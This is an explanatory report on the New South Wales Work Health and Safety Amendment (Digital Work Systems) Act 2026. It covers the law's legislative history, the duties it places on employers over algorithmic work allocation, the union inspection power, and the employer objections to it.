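# The New South Wales digital work systems safety law and the Australian Council of Trade Unions

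## What is the law, and how did it come to be passed?

The Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 is a law of New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, about the computer systems that businesses use to manage their workers. It requires businesses to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that a "digital work system" (an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform) does not put workers' health and safety at risk. It also allows union officials who hold safety permits to require a business to help them inspect such a system when they suspect a breach of safety law. Parliament passed the Act on 12 February 2026, but most of it takes effect only on dates the government proclaims. In June 2026, neither the duties on businesses nor the inspection power had started.

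### Safety law and the unions

Each Australian state makes its own workplace safety law. Every state except Victoria bases its law on the model work health and safety (WHS) laws, which Safe Work Australia, a national policy body, maintains. The model laws have no legal force until a parliament enacts them, as the law firm Hamilton Locke explains in *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty* (2026), and parliaments make local changes when they do. New South Wales enacted its version as the Work Health and Safety Act 2011. SafeWork NSW, a state regulator separate from Safe Work Australia, enforces it.

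The central provision of that Act is the primary duty of care in section 19. It requires a "person conducting a business or undertaking", or PCBU, to protect its workers' health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable. The term is wider than "employer" because it also covers firms that engage contractors, as delivery platforms do. The duty is general, so it applies to rosters as well as forklifts, and it extends to psychological harm. Safety lawyers use the term "psychosocial hazard" for a feature of work that can cause this harm, such as an excessive workload or intrusive monitoring.

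Unions have a formal role in policing these duties. An official with a WHS entry permit may enter a workplace to look into a suspected contravention of the Act, and all permit holders are union officials, according to Global Workplace Insider's *NSW Parliament passes Digital Work Systems Bill* (2026). Mallesons' *AI related changes coming to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* notes that, once inside, they could already inspect any work system, consult workers and copy documents. The new inspection power extends this right by obliging the business to help. That help matters more with a scheduling algorithm than with a scaffold, which an official can inspect unaided.

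Unions NSW is the peak body for unions in New South Wales. Individual unions affiliate to it, and it lobbies the state government on their behalf. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) does the same nationally. Unions NSW is one of the state labour councils in the ACTU's network, and many unions belong to both bodies, but the two bodies have their own officers and run their own campaigns.

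### The inquiry and the first attempts

The proposal to regulate how software assigns work came from a parliamentary inquiry. In 2020 the Legislative Council, the upper house of the state parliament, set up a select committee on technological change and the future of work. When the NSW Government introduced the bill, it noted that the committee had received 53 submissions, held seven public hearings and visited an Amazon distribution centre. The committee reported in 2022. Its first four findings, which the Labor MP Greg Warren read to the lower house in *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2026), all concern gig workers. The committee found that the state lagged behind others in regulating their work, and that they lacked a minimum wage and paid leave, the power to negotiate with platforms, and a low-cost tribunal to hear their disputes.

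The committee was more tentative on safety, recommending that the government "consider" amending WHS law to regulate the allocation of work through "software/platforms/code/algorithms/apps". The aims were worker safety, appropriate workloads, compliance with industrial instruments (the awards and agreements that fix pay and conditions), non-discriminatory practices, and a fair distribution of work. The eventual Act included workloads and discrimination, but not industrial instruments or fair distribution. It also included performance metrics and surveillance, which the recommendation had not named.

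Warren told the house that the previous government had done nothing with the recommendation. That may be fair, but Labor took office in March 2023 and did not propose its own provisions until August 2025.

The first attempt to legislate on digital work systems came on 26 June 2025, when Abigail Boyd, a Greens member of the upper house, moved amendments to a government bill on industrial relations. They included new duties on businesses over workload, surveillance and algorithmic work allocation, and a power for permit holders to inspect digital systems. The Council accepted three of Boyd's six amendments and rejected three, according to The House in Review's *In the House Thursday 26 June 2025* (2025), a post on the Legislative Council's blog. The digital duty was among those rejected. (Hamilton Locke dates the attempt to 25 June, but the Council's own record is the better source.) The underlying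 bill passed and strengthened unions in other ways. Permit holders gained wider rights to gather evidence, such as by taking photographs or air quality measurements, and courts gained the power to award part of a penalty to a union that had brought the prosecution.

Six weeks later the government proposed its own digital duty. It put the provisions in Schedule 4 of the Workers Compensation Legislation Amendment (Reform and Modernisation) Bill 2025, which Sophie Cotsis, the minister for industrial relations and for work health and safety, introduced on 6 August. HSF Kramer (2025), a law firm, counted this as the third round of changes to the WHS Act that year. The new duty resembled a slimmed-down version of the Greens' duty. It defined a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation, online platform or software", and required businesses to ensure that the allocation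 of work by such a system posed no risk to "any person", as Hamilton Locke's *NSW Government proposes new Digital Work System Duty to the WHS Act* (2025) sets out.

### Why the provisions became a separate bill

Schedule 4, which contained the digital provisions, was a small part of a bill mainly about workers compensation. In May 2025 the government had introduced a first workers compensation bill, which would have limited claims for psychological injury. Its most disputed part would have raised the degree of permanent impairment a worker had to show before getting long-term benefits. When the upper house sent that bill to an inquiry, the government put largely identical reforms into the August bill and added the digital provisions. Oddly, the August bill made businesses answerable for psychological harm from algorithms while narrowing what psychologically injured workers could claim.

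Both compensation bills went to a parliamentary committee, which reported on 3 November 2025, according to TurksLegal's *Status of Wide Scale Changes to NSW Workers Compensation Scheme* (2025). Parliament passed the first bill on 18 November, but only after removing the higher impairment thresholds. The government planned to amend the second to match a compromise that independent crossbenchers had offered, according to its *Next steps for workers compensation reform*. By the morning of 19 November, one of those independents, Alex Greenwich, had circulated detailed amendments that staged the starting dates for the impairment rules out to 2029 (*Workers Compensation Legislation Amendment (Reform and Modernisation) Bill 2025*, 2025). Cotsis introduced the digital provisions as a separate bill the same day.

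The split was most likely meant to protect a delicate deal over psychological injury claims. The August bill had come to include that deal, which had nothing to do with the digital provisions. Those provisions had their own opponents, mostly employers alarmed at union access, so leaving them in would have given members a second reason to vote against the compensation changes. This is an inference from the order of events, but it fits what happened later. The upper house passed the stripped-down compensation bill in the first sitting week of February 2026, the same week it received the digital bill.

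Cotsis also changed the text. The duty now protected "workers", whereas the August version had covered any person. The new text dropped the word "software" from the definition, which Mallesons reports was an attempt to address concerns that it would capture email and other messaging systems. It is doubtful that the deletion achieved much, because algorithms and automation in an office are nearly always software, and "online platform" could plausibly describe a web-based email service. After the bill passed, business groups and some lawyers still warned that inspections could reach internal emails. The deletion does make it harder to argue that a program falls under the Act merely because it is a program.

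The bill also gained a clause requiring the minister to review the provisions if the national model laws come to cover substantially the same subject. The clause was the government's response to stakeholders' complaints that New South Wales was diverging from the other states.

Cotsis told the lower house that the primary duty already captured the risks of digital technologies, and that naming them "removes any ambiguity and clarifies its scope". She argued for inspection because individual workers often cannot see how a system operates, so they are badly placed to spot its risks, and a permit holder can ask on their behalf.

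### The vote, and the two dates in the title

The lower house was debating the bill by 3 February 2026 and passed it, with amendments, on 5 February. The state treasurer, Daniel Mookhey, introduced it in the upper house that evening. The upper house passed it on 12 February with further changes, including a requirement for 48 hours' notice of a digital inspection and a bar on inspections until SafeWork NSW publishes guidelines. The lower house agreed to those changes the same day, and the bill received assent on 18 February as Act No 5 of 2026, according to NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2025).

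The vote was 20 to 17, according to *NSW passes controversial Digital Work Systems Bill amid warnings from safety experts*, an article in HCAMag, a trade magazine for human resources managers. The article does not name the chamber, but so few votes would fit the upper house, which has 42 members, better than the lower house, which has 93. The opposition Liberals and Nationals voted against the final bill despite securing some of the amendments, their leaders said in *Minns Labor Government grant unions access to businesses' digital systems* (2026).

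Labor holds only 15 of the 42 seats, so at least five of the twenty votes came from other parties or independents. The Greens are the most likely source, since they had tried to legislate a digital duty themselves and complained that the government's bill did not go far enough. But they have only four seats, so at least one vote came from someone else, and it is unclear who. In *NSW Government gives unions new digital power to access every workplace*, the Business Council of Australia, a lobby group for large companies that opposed the bill, thanked the opposition and members from the Animal Justice Party, the Shooters, Fishers and Farmers and the Libertarians for their work on amendments, but this doesn't show how they voted on the final bill.

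The law is cited with both 2025 and 2026 in its title, but there is only one measure, and the Act's proper date is 2026. Cotsis introduced it in November 2025 as the Digital Work Systems Bill 2025. When it left the lower house in February, the year in the short title of the reprinted text was changed to 2026, as NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) shows. Parliament's website still lists the bill under 2025, and several law firms and Unions NSW kept using the old title after it passed.

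### The case that Unions NSW made

Mark Morey, the secretary of Unions NSW, presented the August 2025 version of the proposal as an overdue update. "We're trying to bring health and safety laws into the 21st century," he said, according to *NSW Proposes Regulation of Workplace AI*, a page on the Victorian union safety site OHS Reps. His language was sharper by February 2026, when he said that AI was "dangerously intensifying work" as the bill went to the upper house, according to SmartCompany's *The Debate Over NSW Workplace AI Oversight Laws, Explained* (2026). In this debate, work intensification means that a system sets a pace or load that people cannot safely sustain and then measures them against it.

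Unions NSW made its fullest case for the law in its release on the bill's passage, *New bill protects workers from AI excesses*. It said the law would curb unsafe AI-driven work practices, automated rostering and invasive surveillance, and argued that employers should be held responsible when such systems hurt people. Morey's main principle was that "technology should serve the workforce rather than exploiting it", and according to the release, businesses using these tools responsibly had nothing to fear.

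Some of this went further than the bill. Morey said the laws guaranteed "real human oversight" when an algorithm decides a worker's hours, pay or pace of work. The bill required businesses to consider whether work allocation by a digital system led to excessive workloads, unreasonable metrics, excessive monitoring or unlawful discrimination. It did not mention pay or require a human to review an algorithm's decisions, though a business might well choose to add human review to meet its duty.

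Unions NSW also cited a Redbridge poll of 1,507 workers in the state, in which 38% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 69% supported tougher regulation. The poll shows support for regulation in general, but it is little evidence of support for union inspections, the part of the bill in dispute.

The nearest concrete example was at the distribution centres of the supermarket chain Woolworths, where members of the United Workers Union took industrial action in 2024 over the Framework, a system that set and monitored productivity targets by algorithm. The union argued that the system put unsafe and unsustainable pressure on staff. The Labor MP Nathan Hagarty, who had stood with the workers at the Erskine Park warehouse, told the lower house that the dispute was "the canary in the coalmine" in *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* (2026). The dispute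 is good evidence that the problem had reached New South Wales. It also shows that workers could contest such a system before any digital duty existed, though they had to strike to do so.

The government relied more on examples from gig work. *Putting Safety First in the Digital Age* described app workers who faced penalties for taking breaks or refusing an unsafe delivery route, and cited more than 366 incidents involving food delivery riders in the state, seven of them fatal. The release does not give a period for that count or say how many of the incidents were related to an app's instructions. The count shows that the work is dangerous, but not how much of the danger comes from the algorithm. Warren quoted somewhat better evidence on that point from a submission to a 2024 federal inquiry. The submission described a study of drivers under automated management, in which time pressure increased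 speeding and driving while fatigued.

Affiliated unions campaigned too. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank and insurance staff, asked supporters to call on their local MP and upper house members to back the bill, on a page headed *AI should never put workers at risk*. The union argued that some employers were using new technology to sidestep their safety responsibilities. It also said the law would "give workers powers to inspect digital systems", which is imprecise because only union officials with permits have that power.

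The ACTU does not appear in the documents from this campaign. Unions NSW's release on the bill's passage does not mention it, and neither do the statements from the government, the opposition and the Business Council. The ACTU may have helped in private, but Unions NSW and its affiliates did the public work. The ACTU's documented efforts are federal and came later. In October 2026 it backed the findings of a national safety review that proposed protections from AI and workplace surveillance (*Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*, 2026). In November its secretary, Melissa Donnelly, told a federal parliamentary committee on AI that existing workplace rules did not adequately protect workers, and called for a regulator with enforcement powers (Sugue, *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*, 2026).

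## What must employers do, and what may union officials inspect?

The Act makes three main changes to the Work Health and Safety Act 2011. It extends the primary duty of care, creates a separate duty for systems that allocate work, and lets union officials with permits demand help with inspections. None of these changes had taken effect by June 2026, although the older general duty already applied to the software that businesses use.

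### The duties on employers

The Act doesn't define the four terms that make up a digital work system (algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation and online platform) or set a threshold of complexity, so a spreadsheet formula that sorts staff into shifts is arguably an algorithm. This breadth matters more for inspections than for employers' duties. An employer has to fix a system only if it puts workers' health or safety at risk, but the definition helps decide what a union official can ask to see. The law firm Mallesons, in *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, treats the reach of the definition as a key issue that Parliament left open.

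The first duty is added to section 19(3), which lists particular things the primary duty of care includes, such as safe structures and safe systems of work. A new item, (c1), requires a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that workers' health and safety "is not put at risk from the use of digital work systems". The list opens with the words "without limiting", so its items spell out the general duty and do not narrow it. For this reason, SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* describes the item as clarifying the existing duty. Employers fought the law partly over whether the item adds anything of substance.

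The second duty, in a new section 21A, is about the allocation of work. Subsection (1) requires a business to ensure, again so far as is reasonably practicable, that work allocated by a digital work system does not put a worker's health and safety at risk. Subsection (2) requires the business to consider whether allocating work in this way creates any of four risks:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
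- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination.

In the print that NSW Parliament produced on 5 February, subsection (2) covers allocation of work "by or using" a digital system, so it also applies when a supervisor assigns jobs on a program's recommendation. But all four risks must come from the allocation of work. A program that only logs keystrokes therefore seems to fall outside section 21A, however intrusive it is. If such a program harms workers' health, the employer would be responsible under section 19.

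Both duties protect "workers", who include employees, contractors, labour hire staff and volunteers, so delivery riders qualify. The parent Act, the *Work Health and Safety Act 2011 No 10* (NSW Legislation, 2011), also prevents a business from transferring its duty to someone else. Holding Redlich, a law firm, expects businesses to rely on software suppliers to help assess their systems. Businesses can do that, but they remain legally responsible even if a supplier assures them that its product is safe.

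### "Ensure" and "consider"

The two verbs in section 21A impose different duties. A duty to ensure safety requires a result, within limits. Section 17 of the parent Act requires the business to eliminate a risk so far as is reasonably practicable and, if it can't, to minimise it. To judge what is reasonably practicable under section 18, the business weighs how likely the harm is, how bad it could be, what it knows "or ought reasonably to know" about the risk, and what remedies are available and suitable. It considers cost last, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Because the test covers what a business ought to know, an employer that never asked how its opaque scheduling software sets the pace of work can't easily plead ignorance.

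Subsection (2) requires every business that allocates work by or using a digital system to consider the four risks, with no "reasonably practicable" qualification. It does not prohibit heavy workloads or close monitoring, and it doesn't require a written record. But an employer that considers the risks and finds that its targets are injuring people then knows about the hazard, which makes inaction much harder to defend under subsection (1).

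Summaries of the law often blur the two duties in section 21A. *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, in the Law Society's journal (LSJ), merges them by describing the section as requiring businesses to assess and control the risks. *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, SafeWork NSW's page on its planned guidelines, mentions only the duty to consider risks and omits the other. *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (Greenwood, 2026), a guide for members of the employer group Business NSW, treats the duties as separate, which is the better reading of the text. The distinction matters most for discrimination, because an unfair roster may break discrimination law without endangering anyone's health. In that case, section 21A only requires the employer to have considered the risk.

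Safe Work Australia's *Jurisdictional Comparison Table* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a company that breaches a safety duty in New South Wales at $779,145 for a category 3 offence, which is a failure to comply with the duty. The maximum is $2,326,910 for category 2, where the failure exposes someone to a risk of death or serious harm, and $11,606,824 for category 1, which involves gross negligence or recklessness. Section 21A is one of the Act's safety duties, so failing to consider the four risks is probably a category 3 offence. Early prosecutions seem unlikely, because Holding Redlich expects SafeWork NSW to start with education and improvement notices, which order a business to fix a problem. Holding Redlich also reports that the regulator has committed to engaging about 20 specialist psychosocial inspectors whose work will include digital systems.

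### The inspection power

Unions apply to the state's Industrial Relations Commission for their officials' entry permits, according to SafeWork NSW's *Guide to workplace right of entry*. Under the amended section 118, an official who enters a workplace over a suspected breach of safety law will be able to require "reasonable assistance to access and inspect" a digital work system relevant to the suspected breach.

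The official must give notice during business hours, at least 48 hours and no more than 14 days before entering, according to Ashurst's *Australia's first specific safety laws*. The official must also follow SafeWork NSW's guidelines. Since 13 October 2025, permit holders who come to suspect a different breach while on site have been able to pursue that too, according to Greenwood's *Recent Changes Made to the Rights of WHS Entry Permit Holders*. It is unclear whether an official who came about workloads and found signs of excessive surveillance would need to give fresh notice before demanding help with a second system.

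The Act does not define "reasonable assistance". It could mean a login, a supervised demonstration, or an hour with the person who configures the software. An explanation of how the system works might satisfy some officials, but offering only that would be risky if an official needed to see the actual settings, because the section covers assistance "to access and inspect".

A business does not have to help if doing so would break a Commonwealth or state law, most obviously privacy legislation. A confidentiality clause in a software contract does not excuse a business in the same way, because breaching a contract is not contravening a law, but it may affect what assistance is reasonable. Businesses can also withhold legally privileged communications, as Global Workplace Insider notes, but they will need a way to identify them before an official sees the system.

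Refusing or failing to help without a reasonable excuse carries a maximum penalty of 121 penalty units for an individual and 607 for a company. These figures appear in the explanatory note to the bill as introduced, and the amendments did not change them. A penalty unit is a dollar amount that the state adjusts for inflation. At the value of $128.36 that Safe Work Australia listed in August 2026, the maximums are $15,531 for an individual and $77,914 for a company. The company maximum is about a tenth of the maximum for the least serious breach of a safety duty. Mallesons' account of the final law gives lower amounts, $13,310 and $66,770, which are based on an old unit value of $110. *What NSW's Digital Systems Bill could mean for all Australian businesses*, from AHRI, the professional body for human resources staff, repeats these outdated amounts.

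Union officials must not intentionally and unreasonably disrupt work. They also must not use or disclose what they learn for purposes unrelated to the inquiry or to fixing the suspected breach. For example, a union could not lawfully use productivity data from a safety inspection in pay negotiations. There are exceptions, including one for investigating or reporting suspected unlawful activity, so an official who found evidence of wage theft could probably report it. An official who breaks either rule faces a penalty of up to 121 units, and the employer can apply to have the official's permit revoked.

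If the two sides disagree, either can ask SafeWork NSW to send an inspector to help resolve the dispute. The Industrial Relations Commission can also mediate, conciliate or arbitrate. It can suspend or revoke a permit, but it can't give an official more rights than the Act does.

### What Parliament changed in February 2026

The lower house made small changes to the wording of section 21A, and the upper house concentrated on inspections and when the law would start.

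| Subject | Bill as introduced | Act as passed | Changed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination risk | "Discriminatory practices or decision-making" | Only "unlawful" discrimination | Lower house |
| Disputes over entry | No mention | A note pointing to the existing dispute process | Lower house |
| Notice of a digital inspection | No special rule | 48 hours to 14 days | Upper house |
| Guidelines | SafeWork NSW must publish them | It must also consult the public and consider the feedback | Upper house |
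| Earliest use of the power | Any date the government proclaims | At least one month after the first guidelines | Upper house |

The word "unlawful" narrows what an employer has to consider. Software that gives the best shifts to the fastest workers discriminates between people in the ordinary sense, and the original wording might have covered it. The final wording covers that software only if it breaks discrimination law, perhaps by penalising workers with a disability. The change probably came from an independent, because NSW Parliament lists lower house amendment sheets only from independents. The note on disputes changes little, because the commission already had the powers it describes.

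The upper house also allowed SafeWork NSW to issue interim guidelines, or guidelines for a particular class of people, work or workplaces. Mallesons points out that officials cannot use the new power in a workplace until guidelines cover it. SafeWork NSW could therefore start with warehouses and delivery platforms, for example, and cover offices later. The upper house also added a second statutory review of the law.

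### When the law starts

Only three items in the Act's schedule of amendments began when it received assent on 18 February 2026. They allow SafeWork NSW to develop and issue the guidelines. SafeWork NSW says everything else, including the duties on employers and the inspection power, will start on a date the government announces, at least one month after the guidelines are published. Ashurst applies the one-month wait only to the inspection power and says the duties await proclamation. On that reading, the government could start the duties sooner.

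SafeWork NSW plans to consult in three stages. It will first ask selected stakeholders how businesses use digital work systems, what risks they see, and what practical problems the inspection power might raise. It will then go back to stakeholders for help developing a draft. Finally, it will publish the draft on the state's Have Your Say website for four to six weeks of public comment. In June 2026 the regulator was still inviting people to register to be told when public comment would open. Lander & Rogers, a law firm, described consultation as already under way, probably referring to the earlier, targeted consultation.

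The timetable sets a minimum delay of about two months from the release of the draft, made up of four weeks of public comment and a month's wait after publication. SafeWork NSW also has to consider the feedback between those two periods. Information Age's *AI 'supercharging' surveillance of Australian workers* (October 2026) still referred to the measure as legislation that the government had introduced, and mentioned neither guidelines nor a start date.

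Some guides for workers wrongly say that the law already applies. Justiico's *Australia's First AI Workplace Law Is Now in Force* (2026), dated 1 April, makes this mistake and also dates the bill's passage a day late. A week earlier, L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, had noted that SafeWork NSW had not issued any guidelines and that union officials couldn't use their inspection power without them.

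SafeWork NSW's guidelines may not explain employers' duties, because section 118A requires guidelines only about the inspection power. Employers may therefore expect too much from them. Greenwood, for example, wants them to define terms such as "excessive or unreasonable" workloads. Mallesons suggests that employers consult existing codes of practice on psychosocial hazards and fatigue in the meantime.

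### An invented example: the warehouse

The following case is invented, and it assumes that the whole Act has started and that the guidelines cover warehouses. It resembles real disputes. Information Age reports that, according to the Australian Workers Union, a distribution centre monitored staff "second to second" and some had panic attacks before going in.

A grocery wholesaler in western Sydney uses software to run its warehouse. The software assigns each picker the next item through a headset and allows a set number of seconds to collect it. It alerts a supervisor when a picker stops for more than 90 seconds, and offers fewer shifts to pickers who often exceed the time limit. A third of the pickers come from a labour hire agency.

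The wholesaler starts with a risk assessment. The software is plainly a digital work system that allocates work, so the company has to consider all four risks. It consults the pickers, as safety law already requires, and checks its injury records. These show that back strains cluster in the last two hours of a shift, which suggests that the workload is too heavy. The clock keeps running during toilet breaks, so the metric looks unreasonable, and the 90-second alert may be unreasonable surveillance. The shift rule has cut a pregnant picker's hours, which may be unlawful discrimination.

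The company then has to act on the risks to health, so far as is reasonably practicable. Stopping the clock during breaks costs almost nothing, so the company has no good reason to leave it running. Slowing the pace late in a shift would mean hiring more staff, but the company can rely on that cost only after weighing it against the injuries. If it fixes the clock but leaves the pace alone because the software vendor says the target is standard in the industry, that is a weak defence, given the company's own injury records. The company is also responsible for the agency pickers, because it directs their work, and the agency has its own duty towards them.

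A picker complains to the union. On Monday morning an official with a permit gives notice of entry for Thursday morning, citing a suspected breach of sections 19 and 21A. The official asks the company to show how the program calculates the target, what settings the warehouse has chosen, and how pick rates have compared with injuries over the past three months.

The company's simplest lawful option is to comply. An analyst could sit with the official, open the settings and display pick rates with the names removed. The company could first offer to explain the calculation, which might satisfy the official. It could decline to open the customer pricing held in the same program, because prices have nothing to do with the suspected breach. It could also withhold its lawyers' advice about the injuries, and a picker's medical details if privacy law forbids their disclosure. If the vendor's contract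 keeps the source code secret, the company could argue that reasonable assistance includes showing the settings but not handing over the code. If the official had given only 24 hours' notice, the company could have refused to assist until it received proper notice.

A company that refuses outright to cooperate because its software is commercially sensitive would risk a penalty of up to $77,914 at the August 2026 value, and the official could take the dispute to the commission. If the company does cooperate and the official concludes that the pace of work is dangerous, the official cannot order a slower one. The usual next step would be to take the evidence to SafeWork NSW, whose inspectors can issue an improvement notice. Ignoring that notice could cost the company up to $389,700.

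## Why did employers oppose the law, and how well do their objections hold?

Ten employer bodies issued a joint statement against the bill in the first week of February 2026, while the lower house was debating it. They included the Business Council of Australia, the Australian Industry Group, the Tech Council of Australia and the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia (COSBOA). According to COSBOA's *Joint Statement*, the bill would expose sensitive data, disrupt workplaces and make New South Wales "an outlier and an investment killer". Business NSW, which represents almost 50,000 businesses, campaigned separately, and the Liberals and Nationals argued the employers' case in Parliament. One of the opposition's two amendment sheets on the NSW Parliament website has "BCA1" in its file name, presumably for the Business Council of Australia.

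The ten bodies did not dispute that employers should answer for unsafe software, but they argued that existing law already required this. Their main complaint was that the new law would let union officials inspect the software.

### Rostering apps and email

When the government introduced the bill in November 2025, the Business Council of Australia complained that it covered "almost every piece of software used in modern workplaces", from simple rostering tools to email. In *NSW Government introduces unprecedented and productivity sapping union power*, the council blamed this on the bill not defining artificial intelligence, algorithm or automation. COSBOA had objected to the August version on similar grounds, and its chair, Matthew Addison, called it "a sledgehammer to crack a nut" in Dynamic Business' *Everyday business software could trigger union inspections under proposed NSW law*. He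 argued that the government was worried about gig platforms but had written rules that would also apply to cafés and tradespeople.

The employers are right that the definition is broad. An app that fills shifts automatically is a digital work system on any ordinary reading, and section 21A has no exemption for small firms or simple tools. Once the section takes effect, a café that rosters staff with such an app will have to consider the four risks it lists.

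For most cafés this should take very little work. An owner who checks the roster and finds that nobody has an unreasonable load has probably done enough, because an owner has to act only if there is a risk to health or safety.

COSBOA wanted the government to exclude standard off-the-shelf software and businesses with fewer than 50 employees from the law. Both exclusions would have left large gaps, because off-the-shelf software can set a warehouse's pick rates, and a delivery platform can engage thousands of riders as contractors while employing only a handful of people. Automated rostering is also used outside gig work. In the Redbridge poll for Unions NSW, 24% of workers said AI was doing their rosters, according to Net FM's *New poll reveals rising worker anxiety about AI*.

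### What an official could see

After the bill passed, the Business Council of Australia said the law gave unions a right to see internal emails, payroll and HR files, health records, customer databases and financial platforms. Its chief executive, Bran Black, had made the argument at greater length in a *Daily Telegraph* article, which Pollock (2026) quotes in *Industry hits back at NSW's digital access bill for unions*. Black wrote that officials could demand access "based on little more than suspicion", and that nobody who had used these systems would believe a business could neatly quarantine the personal data in them.

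The list of files is misleading without the condition attached to it. An official can require help only with a system relevant to a suspected breach of safety law, and section 117 of the parent Act requires the suspicion to be reasonable. The state treasurer, Daniel Mookhey, relied on this condition in the upper house on 5 February. "Permit holders cannot go on a fishing expedition through a work system," he said, according to SmartCompany. He added that the regulator would consult publicly on the guidelines, and called the idea that officials would change digital systems "fanciful". The NSW Government also pointed out that privacy protections and penalties for misusing inspection powers would still apply.

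Mookhey's answer addresses the case of an official who has no safety concern, but it is weaker when an official has a real concern and sees unrelated information while investigating it. Lander & Rogers warns that officials may have a low threshold for suspecting a breach, and that the relevant system may be hard to separate from information the employer has a legal duty to protect.

Greenwood, writing for Business NSW, gives the best example. Some builders run their whole business through a single portal. An official who opens it to check how the builder allocates work might also see that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning, or what margin the builder makes on wages. The date of the pour would be useful to a union because a stoppage that day would cost the builder far more than one on a quiet day. The law prohibits officials from using what they learn for unrelated purposes,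 but it would be very hard to prove that a union had timed a stoppage using something an official saw in the portal.

Penalties after the event don't solve this problem, so the builder's protection depends largely on how the inspection is run. A supervised session that shows only the relevant screens would protect the builder much better than handing over a password. SafeWork NSW could recommend such sessions in its guidelines, but Parliament voted for the power before the guidelines existed, so employers had good reason to be uneasy about its practical limits.

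Some of the bill's supporters gave employers further reason for concern. When Sophie Cotsis, the responsible minister, introduced the August version, her examples of what officials could inspect included "code or algorithms, performance metrics, records, data logs, and audit trails", according to Mondaq's *Use of AI and automation in the workplace to be regulated*. The Labor MP Nathan Hagarty told the lower house in February that unions would be able to "demand the underlying data" if an automated camera system wrongly flagged workers as suspicious (NSW Parliament debate, 4 February). Cotsis was more cautious in her November speech, saying that reasonable assistance meant either letting the official inspect the system or explaining how it works, according to Mallesons. That should help an employer who offers an explanation first, although the wording of the Act is less favourable to employers.

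Black also objected that a union needs no court approval before it asks for access, so an employer worried about its data must "comply or lawyer up". The premier, Chris Minns, described the same arrangement as a safeguard, telling Parliament that if an employer did not provide access, "then a court determines it", Net FM reports. Black is right that no court checks the request beforehand, but an employer can also ask SafeWork NSW to send an inspector to help resolve the dispute. The joint statement's claim that small firms would face penalties if they "hesitate or seek advice" is hard to sustain under the final Act, because the 48 hours' notice gives a firm some time to call a lawyer or its industry association.

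COSBOA softened its criticism after the amendments. In November, Addison had called the bill a "trojan horse", according to Dynamic Business. In COSBOA's *New digital access laws must not impose unworkable compliance burden*, released the day after the bill passed, he welcomed the notice period, the guidelines and the promised review. He still argued that small firms faced a different level of risk because they often keep customer, staff and operational records in one system. This is a fair point, and the guidelines could address it because SafeWork NSW can write separate guidelines for particular kinds of workplace.

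### How new is the power?

Black wrote that the bill gave union officials "a brand-new right" to look inside nearly all the software a business uses. SafeWork NSW disagrees, explaining on its page about the guidelines that permit holders already have a right to inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, including digital ones. The new part is the power to require the business to help. Cotsis had similarly told Parliament that the assistance power complemented the existing right in section 118.

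The right to inspect is therefore not "unprecedented". But the practical change is larger than the legal one, because a right to inspect a password-protected program is of little use if the employer can refuse to log in. So employers are right to expect officials to see more than they do now.

Unions NSW exaggerated in the other direction. Its secretary, Mark Morey, called the law "a breakthrough for hundreds of thousands of workers" because it explicitly held employers responsible for harm from AI, as HRD's *NSW’s digital work laws spark fierce battle over AI* reports. But employers were already responsible for that harm under the general duty, so Morey, like Black, presented something already in the law as new. The assistance power is much closer to a breakthrough, but it had not started by June 2026.

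It is less clear what officials can do until the new power starts. SafeWork NSW's explanation implies that they can still inspect a digital system under the old right, but cannot insist on help. Mallesons says an official cannot enter a workplace to inspect digital systems until guidelines cover such inspections. SafeWork NSW's view seems better, because the Act adds a power to section 118 and the guidelines concern only that power.

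The existing right also matters for Business NSW's main counterproposal. In *Heavy‑handed AI rules set to slug NSW business* (2026), the group asked the government to let only SafeWork NSW inspectors access and inspect digital systems, and noted that the state had recently appointed 51 new inspectors for $127 million. This is the employers' most constructive idea. A government inspector has no wage claim to pursue or members to recruit, so most of the worry about misuse would disappear.

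It would also have taken away a right that union officials already had. They could still have inspected forklifts and paper rosters, but not a roster on a screen. And 51 extra inspectors would be few for the "hundreds of thousands" of businesses that Business NSW said the bill would affect. Whether the trade is worth making depends largely on how often one thinks officials abuse their permits. Black said in the Business Council of Australia's *New polling shows voters reject union digital powers* that unions had a record of abusing their access powers. Tim James, the opposition's work health and safety spokesman, said in the statement by Sloane and colleagues that the bill "was not about safety, it was about expanding union influence". The bill did expand union influence, but that does not show that safety was a pretext. Andreas Pekarek and Josh Healy, two academics who study work, support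 Cotsis's safety argument for inspection in *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* (2026), adding that without access to an algorithm it is difficult to prove that it causes unsafe workloads.

### A duty that already existed

The employers' strongest objection was that the new duties duplicated old ones. The joint statement described existing safety law as "technology-neutral" and said it already covered unsafe workloads, rostering and surveillance. Cotsis conceded this when she introduced the bill, and defended the new wording only as a way to remove ambiguity.

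Hagarty, by contrast, said the bill would ensure workers "are not left without protection simply because the hazard is technological". If Cotsis was right, they already had that protection. Neither Hagarty nor Greg Warren, who also spoke for the government, cited a prosecution that had failed because the hazard was software. Such a case would have been the best evidence that the ambiguity was causing harm.

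Mallesons says the clarification might make the general duty less able to adapt to new technology. The duty adapts easily because it names no specific technology, and adding specifics could change that. The risk seems small for the new item in section 19, since the list it joins does not limit the general duty.

The Australian Institute of Health and Safety, a professional body for safety specialists, had a more substantial criticism. Its chair, Celia Antonovsky, said that if an unachievable target exhausts a driver, the risk is essentially the same whether a manager or an algorithm set the target. The institute feared that a law about algorithms would draw attention away from the underlying problems of workload, staffing and job control, according to HRD.

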